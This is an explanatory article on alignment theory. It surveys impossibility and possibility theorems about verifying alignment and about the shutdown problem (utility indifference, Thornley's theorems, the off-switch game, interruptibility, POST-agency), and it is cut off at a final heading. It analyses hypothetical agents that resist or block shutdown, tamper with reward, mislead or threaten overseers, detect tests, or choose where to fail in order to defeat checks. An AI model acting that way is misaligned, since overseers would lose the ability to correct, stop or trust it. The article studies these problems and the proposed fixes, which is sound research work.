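# Impossibility and Possibility Results in AI Alignment Theory

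## What alignment theory tries to prove, and the two kinds of result

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as the people they work for intend. Alignment theory studies this problem mathematically. Researchers define a simplified model of an AI system and the people around it, state what they assume about both, and try to prove what the system will do or what its overseers can find out about it. They take most of their tools from decision theory, game theory, learning theory and computational complexity (the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems).

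An impossibility result, or no-go theorem, is a proof that nothing meeting stated assumptions can have a stated property. A possibility result is a proof that something meeting the assumptions does have the property, usually given by constructing an example. The field's best-known theorems are negative or at least cautionary, and concern agents that resist shutdown, values that behavior does not reveal, and goals that favor gaining power. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory behind language models, describes work on the hard limits of safety as a primary line of inquiry. There are also positive theorems, many of them about schemes in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. It is an open question whether any of these is strong enough to build on.

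In his talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes recent progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical. The fear is that methods supported only by experiments will stop working on a system much more capable than its overseers. Any model that a reputable company releases will have behaved well in testing, but the results would look the same whether it was disposed to behave well or had detected the test. Aaronson argues that to tell these apart, researchers would need theorems about what a model does on inputs unlike any in its training data, and they have almost none.

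Alignment research also has a different burden of proof from most AI research, which shows what a system can do. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), alignment research has to show what nobody can make a system do, and has to bound the worst case rather than the average. If a system scores 99.9% on a benchmark, the 0.1% of cases it got wrong are therefore more informative than the score.

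The right theorems may not exist. A theorem needs a precise statement, and Aaronson wonders whether most of the problem is turning "this AI will be nice" into mathematics. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, lists five different things an "aligned" system could conform to: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A proof about one may not apply to the others.

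### Agents, rewards and hard problems

Theorems about agents usually start from a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A reward function is similar, but it scores what the agent does or brings about at each step. The agent is modeled as maximizing reward. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation.

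The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Those probabilities don't depend on earlier history. A delivery robot's state might be its position, battery level and the parcels left to deliver, with a reward of 1 for each delivery. The best policy maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

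Theorems about oversight use complexity theory. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n. Exponential growth is far faster. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, finding a school timetable without clashes may take very long, but checking a finished one is quick. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves any NP-hard problem, though nobody has proved it. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One example is working out who can force a win in a board game of limited length.

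A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input, even with unlimited time. Alan Turing's example was whether a given program will ever stop. An oracle is a black box that answers queries, and in alignment theory it usually represents human judgment.

### The logical form of each result

An impossibility result has the form "every system satisfying assumptions A lacks property P". Equivalently, any system with P must violate at least one assumption in A, so the theorem also gives a list of assumptions that could be dropped to try to achieve P. That list is complete only if A spells out everything the proof assumes.

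In *No-Go Theorems*, Dardashti (2021) divides an impossibility result in physics into physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them, the framework of the proof, and a goal that contradicts the rest (sometimes together with accepted background facts). Giving up any one of these removes the contradiction. In 1967, for example, Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time combine with the internal symmetries of particles only in a trivial way, and most physicists stopped looking for a nontrivial combination. By 1974, three groups with other aims had found one, using a more general kind of algebra than Coleman and Mandula had tacitly assumed.

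A possibility result has the form "there is a procedure that secures P for every case in class C using at most k resources", where k usually depends on the size of the case. Because one procedure has to handle all of C, such a claim is comparatively easy to deny. It is enough to show that, for each procedure, there is a case in C on which it fails or needs more than k resources, and that case may be a very strange one. Großmann argues from hardness theorems that alignment has no general solution, but grants that these theorems do not show every restricted system to be hard to verify. That is a large concession, since a developer has to verify a particular system and can choose to build one that is easier to check.

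### An election as a small example

Suppose an odd number n of people vote yes or no, and an auditor wants to know which side won while reading as few ballots as possible. An auditor who insists on certainty may have to read them all, because if the first n − 1 ballots split evenly, the last one decides the result.

An auditor who accepts a 1% risk of error must still read 98% of the ballots. Suppose two elections have their ballots in the same random order and are identical except for one ballot that decides the result. An auditor who reads m of the n ballots finds the deciding ballot with probability m/n. Otherwise both elections look the same, so the auditor gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one of them. Being right 99% of the time in each election therefore requires m/n to be at least 0.98. The argument proves a negative result by constructing two elections that are hard to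 tell apart. Lipton (2013), in *no go theorems*, remarks that such theorems often follow from a positive result.

Now assume the winning side has at least two thirds of the vote. The auditor draws m ballots at random and declares the sample's majority the winner. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of naming the wrong winner is at most e^(−2md²), where d is the distance between the winner's true share and one half. Here d is at least 1/6, so the chance is at most e^(−m/18), which is below 1% when m is greater than 18 × ln 100 ≈ 82.9. So 83 ballots are enough, regardless of how many people voted.

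Greater confidence requires relatively few extra ballots, with 249 enough to cut the risk to one in a million. A weaker promise requires many more. If the auditor can assume only a 51–49 split, the same formula requires about 23,000 ballots for 99% confidence. The small sample also depends on accepting some risk, because an auditor who wants certainty must see more than a third of the ballots even when the split is two to one. The draws must also be random, since someone who controls which ballots the auditor sees could present 83 votes for the losing side.

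### Five results that share a name

The label "impossibility result" covers many kinds of claim. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty entries and sorts them by mechanism, such as trade-offs between goals or limits on what finite data can teach. It marks several as unproven, including Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimize for it. Asking exactly what a theorem excludes is more useful for judging what it implies about AI than sorting it by mechanism.

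A strict impossibility result shows that a goal cannot be achieved, even with unlimited computing power or other resources. The classic example is Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. The only way around such a result is to change the conditions or the goal, as people did after Arrow. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) presents his theorem as the start of a wave of constructive work, which included Amartya Sen's challenge to the framework Arrow had used to pose the question.

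A lower bound shows that a goal requires at least a certain amount of some resource, such as computation or communication, but doesn't rule the goal out. The auditor's 98% is an example. NP-hardness is a conditional version, since it implies that a problem is hard to compute only if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed. Authors often call these impossibility results too. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) models alignment as a group of people and AI systems reaching approximate agreement on a set of objectives, and studies how much they must communicate to do so. A lower bound of this kind makes the goal unreachable in practice only if it exceeds the resources available.

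A class of questions is undecidable if no single program can correctly answer all of them. Many individual questions in the class may still be easy, and a designer can often stay within the easy ones. The strict version of undecidability also assumes unlimited memory, which no real machine has.

A quantity is non-identifiable when the available kind of data, even in unlimited amounts, cannot determine it because different values would produce exactly the same observations. For example, someone who sees only the sum of two numbers cannot work out either number, however many times they see it. As Brcic and Yampolskiy explain, the process that produced the data has already destroyed the information, so neither more data nor more computing can recover it. The missing information can still come from another source.

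Some theorems show that most goals, under a stated way of counting them, make a certain kind of behavior optimal, such as keeping many options open. Such a theorem doesn't rule anything out, because it allows exceptions, and the goals that training actually produces may be among them. It gives a reason for caution, but how strong a reason depends on how well the way of counting matches real training.

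*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) proves that no procedure for verifying alignment can be sound (it never passes a misaligned system), complete (it never fails an aligned one) and fast (it runs in polynomial time). Any two of the three are achievable, although a useless procedure that passes every system counts as complete and fast. The theorem rests on three separate obstacles: verification is NP-hard for simple neural networks, it is undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation, and a fast verifier can test only a limited number of inputs.

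The argument about limited testing has the kind of gap Dardashti describes. Agarwal illustrates the argument with a system that outputs 1 on every input between 0 and 1 that exceeds a threshold θ, and that counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier whose queries all miss that interval cannot tell them apart. But a verifier who knows the standard can query 0.05, and one who can read θ inside the system needs no queries. Agarwal defines the verifier as having the system itself, but in the proof it can use only the answers to its queries. The overall conclusion still holds, because NP-hardness is enough to establish it, but finite testing is an independent barrier only for verifiers who cannot look inside the system.

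### How much a positive result gives

Positive results also differ in strength. The weakest prove only that something exists. For example, John Nash gave a short proof that the first player in the board game Hex has a winning strategy, but the proof doesn't show what the moves are. A similar problem arises in prover-estimator debate, an alignment method in which one AI system argues for an answer while another estimates how likely its claims are to be true. According to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute, the proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time, which is too slow to be of much practical use. The institute suspects that this is unavoidable without further assumptions.

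An explicit construction gives a procedure and the resources it requires, as the auditor's sampling rule does. Alongside the negative result, Nayebi also gives algorithms that reach agreement and calls them "achievability certificates". A reader can then compare the lower bound with what a known method requires, which is more useful than either number alone.

A conditional guarantee depends on a premise about the world that the theorem does not establish. Most guarantees proposed for advanced AI are of this type. UK AISI's alignment team expects tests on current models to be too weak and full formal verification to be too hard, so it aims for "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a training process meets a specification if it receives enough good human data, training time and network capacity. Separate evidence then has to show that real training has enough of each. Even with that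 evidence, such a theorem would typically guarantee success in all but a small fraction of cases and treat the failures as random, but a capable system might choose where to fail. Another proposal, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Großmann objects that its guarantees are only as good as the model and the specification.

A guarantee can depend on conditions and still be useful. The auditor's guarantee also depends on one, that the margin is near two to one, but further random draws can test this, and the audit needs only 83 ballots however large the electorate. A possibility result is a feasibility proof if people can check its assumptions on real systems and its overhead stays manageable as the task grows. Overhead means the extra resources needed to do the task with the guarantee rather than without it. A well-known example from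 quantum computing is the threshold theorem, which shows that machines of any size can work reliably if each part's error rate is below a fixed value.

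## The threshold theorem as a standard for feasibility proofs

A quantum computer stores data in qubits, physical systems that can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and acts on them with operations called gates. Heat, stray fields and imprecise control disturb the qubits, and the errors accumulate. If each gate fails with probability 0.001, a computation of 1,000 gates has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finishing without a failure. With 10,000 gates, the chance is about one in 22,000. Many applications need error rates below 10⁻¹⁰, according to *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024).

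In the mid-1990s some physicists thought this ruled out large quantum computers. *Quantum error correction gets real* (Preskill, 2026) quotes Rolf Landauer's 1995 warning that "small errors will accumulate and cause the computation to go off track". An ordinary computer can correct errors by keeping several copies of its data and taking a majority vote. *Resilient Quantum Computation* (Knill, Laflamme and Zurek) explains that this method does not carry over directly, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state and reading the copies to take the vote would destroy the information in them. A qubit's error can also be of any size, whereas an ordinary bit can only flip.

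### Von Neumann's classical version

The same problem had come up decades earlier for machines built from relays and vacuum tubes. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952) studied how to build a reliable machine from parts that each err with probability ε. His first method runs three copies of a machine and feeds their outputs to a part that reports the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, which is about 0.03% when η is 1%. The voting part can also err, so the final error probability never falls below ε, but repeated voting keeps it from growing if ε is below 1/6. Above that value, the error probability approaches 1/2. To make the argument rigorous for any network, von Neumann had to require ε below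 0.73%.

He called this method impractical because the number of parts roughly triples with every step of the computation. A calculation 160 steps deep would multiply the parts by 3¹⁶⁰, or about 2 × 10⁷⁶, which is somewhat more than his figure for the number of electrons in the universe.

His second method replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires. A bundle carries a "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and a "no" if at most 7% are, and after each step extra parts push the bundle back toward all on or all off. The method works for ε below 1.07%. With ε at 0.5%, the chance of a malfunction in one bundled operation is about 3% for 1,000 wires and less than one in a billion for 10,000. A machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes that had to run for eight hours between errors would need bundles of about 14,000 wires. Bundles only a quarter larger would make it 1,600 times more reliable. This was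 far too much hardware for 1952, and ordinary computers never needed it. Classical machines became so close to error-free that people now rarely discuss threshold theorems for them, as nLab's *error threshold theorem* (2025) remarks.

### Codes inside codes

In 1995 and 1996 Peter Shor and Andrew Steane found ways to protect quantum data without copying it. A quantum error-correcting code spreads the information in one qubit over several physical qubits, and the computer checks how these relate to each other instead of reading their values. Suppose, for example, that three ordinary bits should all be equal, but one has flipped. Comparing the first with the second, and the second with the third, reveals which one flipped but not whether the stored value is 0 or 1. Steane's code uses seven qubits and six checks. It can repair an error of any size on any one of the seven, because every such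 error is a combination of a few standard ones, and a code that corrects those also corrects their combinations.

The gates that carry out the checks and repairs are faulty too, and a gate acting on two qubits can spread an error from one to the other. In 1996 Shor showed how to arrange the operations so that errors do not spread out of control. But the error rate his scheme could tolerate fell as a power of the logarithm of the computation's size, so longer computations needed better parts. Aharonov and Ben-Or, in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate*, call the assumption that error rates fall in this way "physically unreasonable". A laboratory with gates of fixed quality could run computations only up to a certain length.

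Aharonov and Ben-Or, Knill and colleagues, and Alexei Kitaev independently removed this weakness in 1996 and 1997 by proving the threshold theorem. *An Introduction to Quantum Error Correction and Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (Gottesman, 2009) proves a version with a fixed threshold error rate, p_th. If each part fails with probability below p_th, then for any chosen ε > 0, any ideal computation of N operations has a noisy counterpart whose output probabilities are within ε of the ideal ones. The counterpart needs more qubits and time steps, but only by a factor that grows as a fixed power of log(N/ε).

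The proof puts the code inside itself. Seven physical qubits form one encoded qubit, seven of those form an encoded qubit at level two, and so on. Because the code repairs any single error, an encoded operation fails only if at least two faults occur close together in the circuit. The probability of that is at most Cp², where p is the error rate of the parts and C counts the pairs of places where two faults could do harm. Encoding therefore helps if Cp² is less than p, which means p must be below 1/C, and 1/C serves as the threshold p_th. Applying the same step k times gives an error rate of

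p_k = p_th (p/p_th)^(2^k).

Suppose p_th is 0.01 and p is 0.001, so that p/p_th is 0.1.

| Level k | Data qubits per encoded qubit | Error per operation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻³ |
| 1 | 7 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 49 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 343 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

The exponent doubles at every level while the number of data qubits grows sevenfold. A fourth level would use 2,401 data qubits, seven times as many as the third, and reduce the error to 10⁻¹⁸, so a computation could be a hundred million times longer. When the parts' error rate is above the threshold, encoding increases the error because each layer of code adds more opportunities for failure than it removes. If p were 0.02, the formula would give 0.04 at level one and 0.16 at level two.

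These numbers are optimistic in two respects. First, the checks and repairs need extra qubits and operations. Knill and colleagues estimate that each level multiplies the total resources by about 2¹⁰, or roughly 1,000, so three levels would multiply them by about a billion. They concede that the overhead "can be quite daunting in practice". Second, the threshold of 0.01 is high. Gottesman gives a proven value of at least 2.73 × 10⁻⁵ for the seven-qubit code, and the first proofs gave about 10⁻⁶.

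### Five tests for a feasibility proof

IBM's *Threshold theorem*, a page from its quantum computing course, presents the theorem as proof that noisy components are no fundamental barrier to quantum computation. Five features of the theorem justify drawing so strong a conclusion from mathematics about idealized circuits, and they can serve as tests for other possibility results, including those about debate and amplification.

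1. The target is defined exactly beforehand. The ideal circuit fixes the correct probability of every output, so there is no dispute about what it means for the noisy machine to come within ε of it. If the promise were only that the machine would be "reliable", its builders could decide afterwards what counted as success.

2. The assumptions concern parts and can be measured. The main one is an error rate per operation, which a laboratory can estimate by running small circuits many times. A theorem could instead assume that the whole machine rarely fails, but this is nearly the conclusion, and nobody could check it before building the machine.

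3. The tolerated error does not shrink as the task grows. Shor's scheme of 1996 fails this test. Under the threshold theorem, parts that are good enough for a long computation are good enough for one of any length.

4. The overhead is modest. Von Neumann's tripling fails badly, because its cost is exponential in the number of steps. In the threshold theorem the cost grows as a power of a logarithm, although with the figures of Knill and colleagues that power is about 10. Squaring the length of a computation could then multiply the cost per operation by about 1,000.

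5. The construction is explicit. The proof specifies the code, the checks, the order of operations and the number of levels. Von Neumann's bundles were missing a piece, a way to shuffle the wires so that errors in neighboring wires stay independent. He proposed a particular shuffle but could only conjecture that it would work.

The fourth test is the least precise, because "modest" covers both how fast the overhead grows and how large it is to begin with. Von Neumann's bundles grow slowly but start at thousands of wires, and the first quantum schemes had the same problem. Growth matters more in a proof, because later work can often reduce a large constant factor, as it did here, whereas exponential growth overtakes any improvement in the parts. But a user has to supply all of the overhead, so a proof with slow growth and an enormous constant is only a partial success.

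### What the theorem left open

The theorem did not settle how large a useful machine has to be, or whether anyone could make parts good enough for it. At a threshold of 10⁻⁶ the prospects were poor. Surface codes, which lay the qubits out on a grid and check small groups of neighbors, have an estimated threshold of 0.1% to 1%, according to IBM. Better codes have thus raised the threshold at least a thousandfold, and by 2024 the best many-qubit machines had two-qubit gate error rates of around 0.1%. Experiments since 2024 have operated below the threshold. Google Quantum AI cut the error 2.14-fold at each increase in code size, and *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Potter, 2026) reports a cut of about 12-fold on a Quantinuum processor.

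Some physical requirements cannot be dropped. The machine must work on many qubits at once, because an idle qubit decays while it waits for repair. It must also prepare fresh qubits during the computation, because qubits prepared at the start would gather too many errors before they were used for checking.

The theorem also allows errors to be correlated, but only if the probability that any r given locations all fail is at most pʳ, so large joint failures must be exponentially rare. Gottesman points out that if this probability fell more slowly with r, there would be a small but significant chance of every qubit failing together, which no code could correct.

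Whether real hardware meets this condition is an empirical question, and some hardware has not. Google's researchers found that high-energy impacts hit their earlier processors about every ten seconds, causing bursts of errors that kept the error rate from falling below about 10⁻⁶. They attribute the improvement in their newer devices to a change in circuit design. In 5.5 hours of running a simpler code on one of these devices, they saw six bursts of another kind, each affecting about 30 neighboring qubits. They do not know the cause, and these bursts currently limit the error rate to about 10⁻¹⁰. This leaves a gap in the case for large machines, but the researchers were able to find it by measurement and may be able to close it by engineering.

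The threshold theorem concerns an opponent that does not plan, although its proof allows for some malice. In Gottesman's version, an adversary may choose the kind of error at each faulty place and coordinate errors across the machine, but which places are faulty is random. Knill and colleagues consider even this much hostility more than builders need to worry about in practice.

The three-level example shows why the restriction on places is essential. Two faults can spoil a block, and two spoiled blocks can spoil a block at the next level, so eight well-placed faults can defeat all three levels. At an error rate of 0.001, the probability that eight particular places all fail is 10⁻²⁴. There are at most 100⁷, or 10¹⁴, harmful sets of eight, which gives the figure of 10⁻¹⁰. An opponent able to choose the places, such as an AI system that chose where to fail, would need only one such set, and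 adding a fourth level would only raise the number of faults needed from eight to sixteen.

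## The shutdown problem: impossibility theorems and proposed constructions

The simplest way to study an AI agent that might work against its overseers is to let it affect its own shutdown button. Suppose running is worth 10 to the agent and being off is worth 0. People will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone and 0.1 if the agent blocks it. Leaving it alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, and blocking it has 0.9 × 10 = 9, so an agent that maximizes expected utility blocks the button. It would do so even if blocking used resources that cut the value of running to 6, since 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 is still more than 5.

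Corrigibility is the property of accepting and not undermining correction or shutdown by the people in charge. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, took the shutdown button as a small test case and looked for a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when people press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get people to press it.
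4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal.

### Paying an agent to shut down

An obvious remedy is to reward shutdown. In the example, let s be the utility of shutting down after a press. Leaving the button alone scores 5 + 0.5s and blocking it scores 9 + 0.1s, so the agent blocks it if s is below 10. If s is above 10, the agent gains by making a press more likely. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both results. They also pointed out that an agent unable to reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that people would press it.

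At s = 10 the agent has no reason to interfere, but only while running is worth exactly 10. Utility indifference, an idea that Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed for an AI with a person standing ready to destroy it, uses a payment that adjusts. In the version of Soares and colleagues, an agent that takes action a and then observes a press receives its shutdown utility plus a correction,

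f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

Here U_N is the ordinary utility function, U_S is one that rewards shutdown, and E is the expected value. The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected from running, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent's expected utility is then the same whether or not the button is pressed, so it will not give up anything to change the probability of a press. It still shuts down on command because the correction does not depend on what it does after the press.

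However, the agent fails the fourth requirement because, until someone presses the button, it behaves exactly like an ordinary maximizer convinced that nobody will. If it were writing software for heavy construction machinery, for example, it would not make the small extra effort needed to have the machines stop on command, however dangerous they were.

The agent also has a reason to have the button pressed when the news is bad. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The agent counts only cases in which the button isn't pressed, and with the arm the only such case is heads, so it values this plan at 10. It therefore builds the arm, which violates the third requirement.

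Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second failure, but that the first was central to the method. They showed that particular formulas fail but did not prove that every utility function does, and they left the problem open.

### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves negative results for a wider class of agents, whose preferences need not come from a utility function. The agent chooses between lotteries, which are sets of possible futures with the probabilities the agent assigns to them. In the first theorem, it can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. As in the opening example, it will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the futures in which it stays on, and to cause one if it prefers those in which it shuts down.

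The first theorem rests on its setting and six further assumptions. The second and third theorems add completeness, and the third also adds patience.

| Assumption | Content | What dropping it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | The agent's choice changes only the chance of a press, not what follows in either case | The off-switch game does this |
| Option set independence | Preferences between two lotteries do not depend on the other options | Utility indifference does this, with the failures above |
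| Backward induction | The agent predicts its next choice and takes it into account | An agent that cannot think one step ahead is of little use |
| Indifference to attempted manipulation | The agent does not care, in itself, whether it tried to manipulate the button | Training an aversion to manipulation does this |
| Indifference to shifts between equals | Moving probability between outcomes the agent ranks equally changes nothing | No clear benefit for shutdown |
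| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | No clear benefit for shutdown |
| Better chances | A higher chance of the preferred outcome is better | The agent could not act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent | Thornley's own proposal does this |
| Patience | The agent will give up something now for enough later | Impatient agents are less useful |

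The first theorem matters only if the agent cares whether it stays on, and the second shows that a useful agent usually will. Suppose an agent whose task is to discover facts prefers more facts to fewer, in both short runs and long ones. If the agent's preferences are complete, it is exactly indifferent between any two options when it prefers neither, and any improvement to one of them breaks the tie. If each run yields between 0 and 5 facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, so it has a preference in at least 30.

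The third theorem allows for manipulation that requires the agent to give something up. An agent might prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first, and be indifferent between shutting down after the first step and running one more step without finding anything. By transitivity, it then prefers 0 facts followed by 101 to 50 facts followed by shutdown, so it will give up 50 facts to stay on for another step. A more patient agent will give up more.

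This makes it risky to rely on a trained aversion to manipulation. An agent could also hide its behavior, mislead or threaten people, or build a decoy button. Developers cannot yet tell whether an aversion learned from a few such cases would extend to the rest, or whether it would outweigh a large gain. Thornley found no assumption in the list that clearly meets both conditions, that developers could train a useful agent to violate it and that violating it would keep the agent safe.

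### A no-go theorem for a single reward

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an impossibility result for agents that maximize a single reward, the usual setup when developers train language models on human feedback. The agent acts in a Markov decision process and sees only part of the state. Shutting down yields zero reward forever, tampering replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest genuine one, and the reward function gives positive scores to catastrophic states that people consider bad. The best policy avoids shutdown whenever continuing to run has positive value, and the agent has an incentive to tamper. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements in every environment of this kind.

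The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Fixing the shutdown reward at zero rules out the compensating rewards that Soares and colleagues tried. The theorem also assumes that the reward function is wrong about catastrophes and that the agent values the inflated reward it would get by tampering. An agent that judged tampering by its current goals might see no benefit in it. The result is a good warning about one common design, but it leaves open what a single reward can achieve in environments without these features.

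### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), gave the agent a reason to leave people in control. The agent aims to satisfy a person's preferences but is unsure what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 6 on average, because a person who knows the action's value will approve it only when it is good. Being allowed to continue is evidence that continuing is good, so this game falls outside the setting of Thornley's first theorem.

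The incentive to defer weakens as the agent becomes more confident that its action is good. If the action is good with probability p (at least one half) and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 10p − 10e and acting at once is worth 20p − 10. Deferring is better only if e is less than 1 − p, the probability that the action is bad. The person's error rate must therefore be below 40% when p = 0.6, and below 1% when p = 0.99.

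Confidence is dangerous if the agent is learning about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent instructed to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It would be uncertain which drugs work best and would study them, but it would still resist anyone trying to stop it from drugging people. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Sven Neth adds that an agent might not value learning, or might value it but not expect to learn people's actual preferences.

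Private information can also make an agent avoid the switch, even when the agent and the person want the same thing and the person is perfectly rational. Suppose an assistant can install a software update that is worth −5 if there is no recent backup and the machine is in use, and 3 otherwise. Only the assistant can see whether there is a backup, and only the person knows whether the machine is in use. Each has a 50% chance, independently. If the assistant always asks, the person approves when the machine is idle and refuses when it is in use, because the update would then be worth −1 on average. This plan yields an average of 1.5. Under the best joint plan, the assistant installs the update without asking when there is a backup, which is half the time, and asks only when there is none. This raises the average to 2.25.

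Here a message about the backup would solve the problem. But Garber, Subramani and colleagues (*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, 2024) found that giving either side more information can make the AI defer more or less, because the information makes new joint plans possible. They conclude that designers may face a tradeoff between higher payoffs and deference.

### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied how interruptions affect an agent that is still learning. Suppose a warehouse robot gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors, but people carry it inside whenever it rains. The robot may learn that outdoor work brings little reward and stop going out.

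Whether interruptions change what an agent learns depends on its learning rule. Many agents keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After the agent receives reward r and reaches state s′, Q-learning moves this estimate toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over possible next actions a′. This target uses the next action with the highest estimate, even if a person is about to force a different one. Sarsa uses the next action that actually happens, so interruptions lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong proved that, given enough exploration, Q-learning can be interrupted without changing the policy it eventually learns, and modified Sarsa to have the same property.

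This is a possibility result, and a developer can easily check which learning rule an agent uses. But it addresses temporary interruptions that bias learning and gives no guarantee about an agent that already understands the button and plans around it. Nayebi notes that neither interruptibility nor utility indifference ensures that a system is honest or that the agents it builds are obedient.

To cover such agents, Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, separate the decision to obey from whether the system and its subagents have actually shut down. According to Nayebi, they prove that a person can expect no net harm if the agent obeys, the person shuts it down whenever running looks worse than stopping, and shutdown itself is harmless on average. The second condition relies heavily on the person to recognize the danger in time.

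### Incomplete preferences

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley drops the assumption of completeness. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible course of events up to shutdown. For example, an agent might prefer more paperclips to fewer when two trajectories are equally long, but have no preference between a longer trajectory and a shorter one. It would still have no preference if a few paperclips were added to one of them, whereas an exactly indifferent agent would then prefer the one with the added paperclips.

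Thornley argues that such an agent would not choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it, as might be expected. A competent agent never completely rules out any length of run, so its actions only shift probability from one length to another. An agent that has no preference among several outcomes should not give anything up to shift probability between them. For example, someone who does not care which ice cream flavor a spinning wheel selects will not bribe the server to bias the wheel. The agent is therefore neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to change how long it is likely to run.

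In Thornley's example, resisting shutdown costs one paperclip at the first step and makes a second step much more likely.

| Choice | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length and allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip in both cases.

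The proof requires that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good at every length and better at one. This condition could fail if, say, disabling the monitoring software freed computing power for the task, so that the agent made more paperclips in the first step. The theorem rules out survival as a motive for disabling the button, but the agent may have other motives.

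Thornley and other colleagues first tested the idea on simple agents, and *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to deep reinforcement learning and language models. Their reward function gives an agent less reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length, which teaches it to vary the length at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes their tests in small grid worlds, where agents collect coins and can press a button to extend the run. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both neutrality, which measures how evenly they spread their choices over the lengths, and usefulness, which measures the share of the available coins they collected given the length of the run.

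Thorstad objects that this definition of usefulness leaves out what the agent loses by being neutral about length. If a short game offers one coin and a long game two, a neutral agent collects 1.5 on average, while an ordinary one extends the game and collects 2. If the long game offers 99, the averages are 50 and 99, but the neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score. Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to that of a tax evader who thinks that, jailed or not, he would be better off not having paid. Thornley's reply to this kind of example is that the reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers one outcome to the other, and the agent has no preference about length. This defends the agent's consistency, but the agent still collects fewer coins. That loss is acceptable if people decide how long a task should run, but serious if the agent must decide.

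### Five ranked utilities

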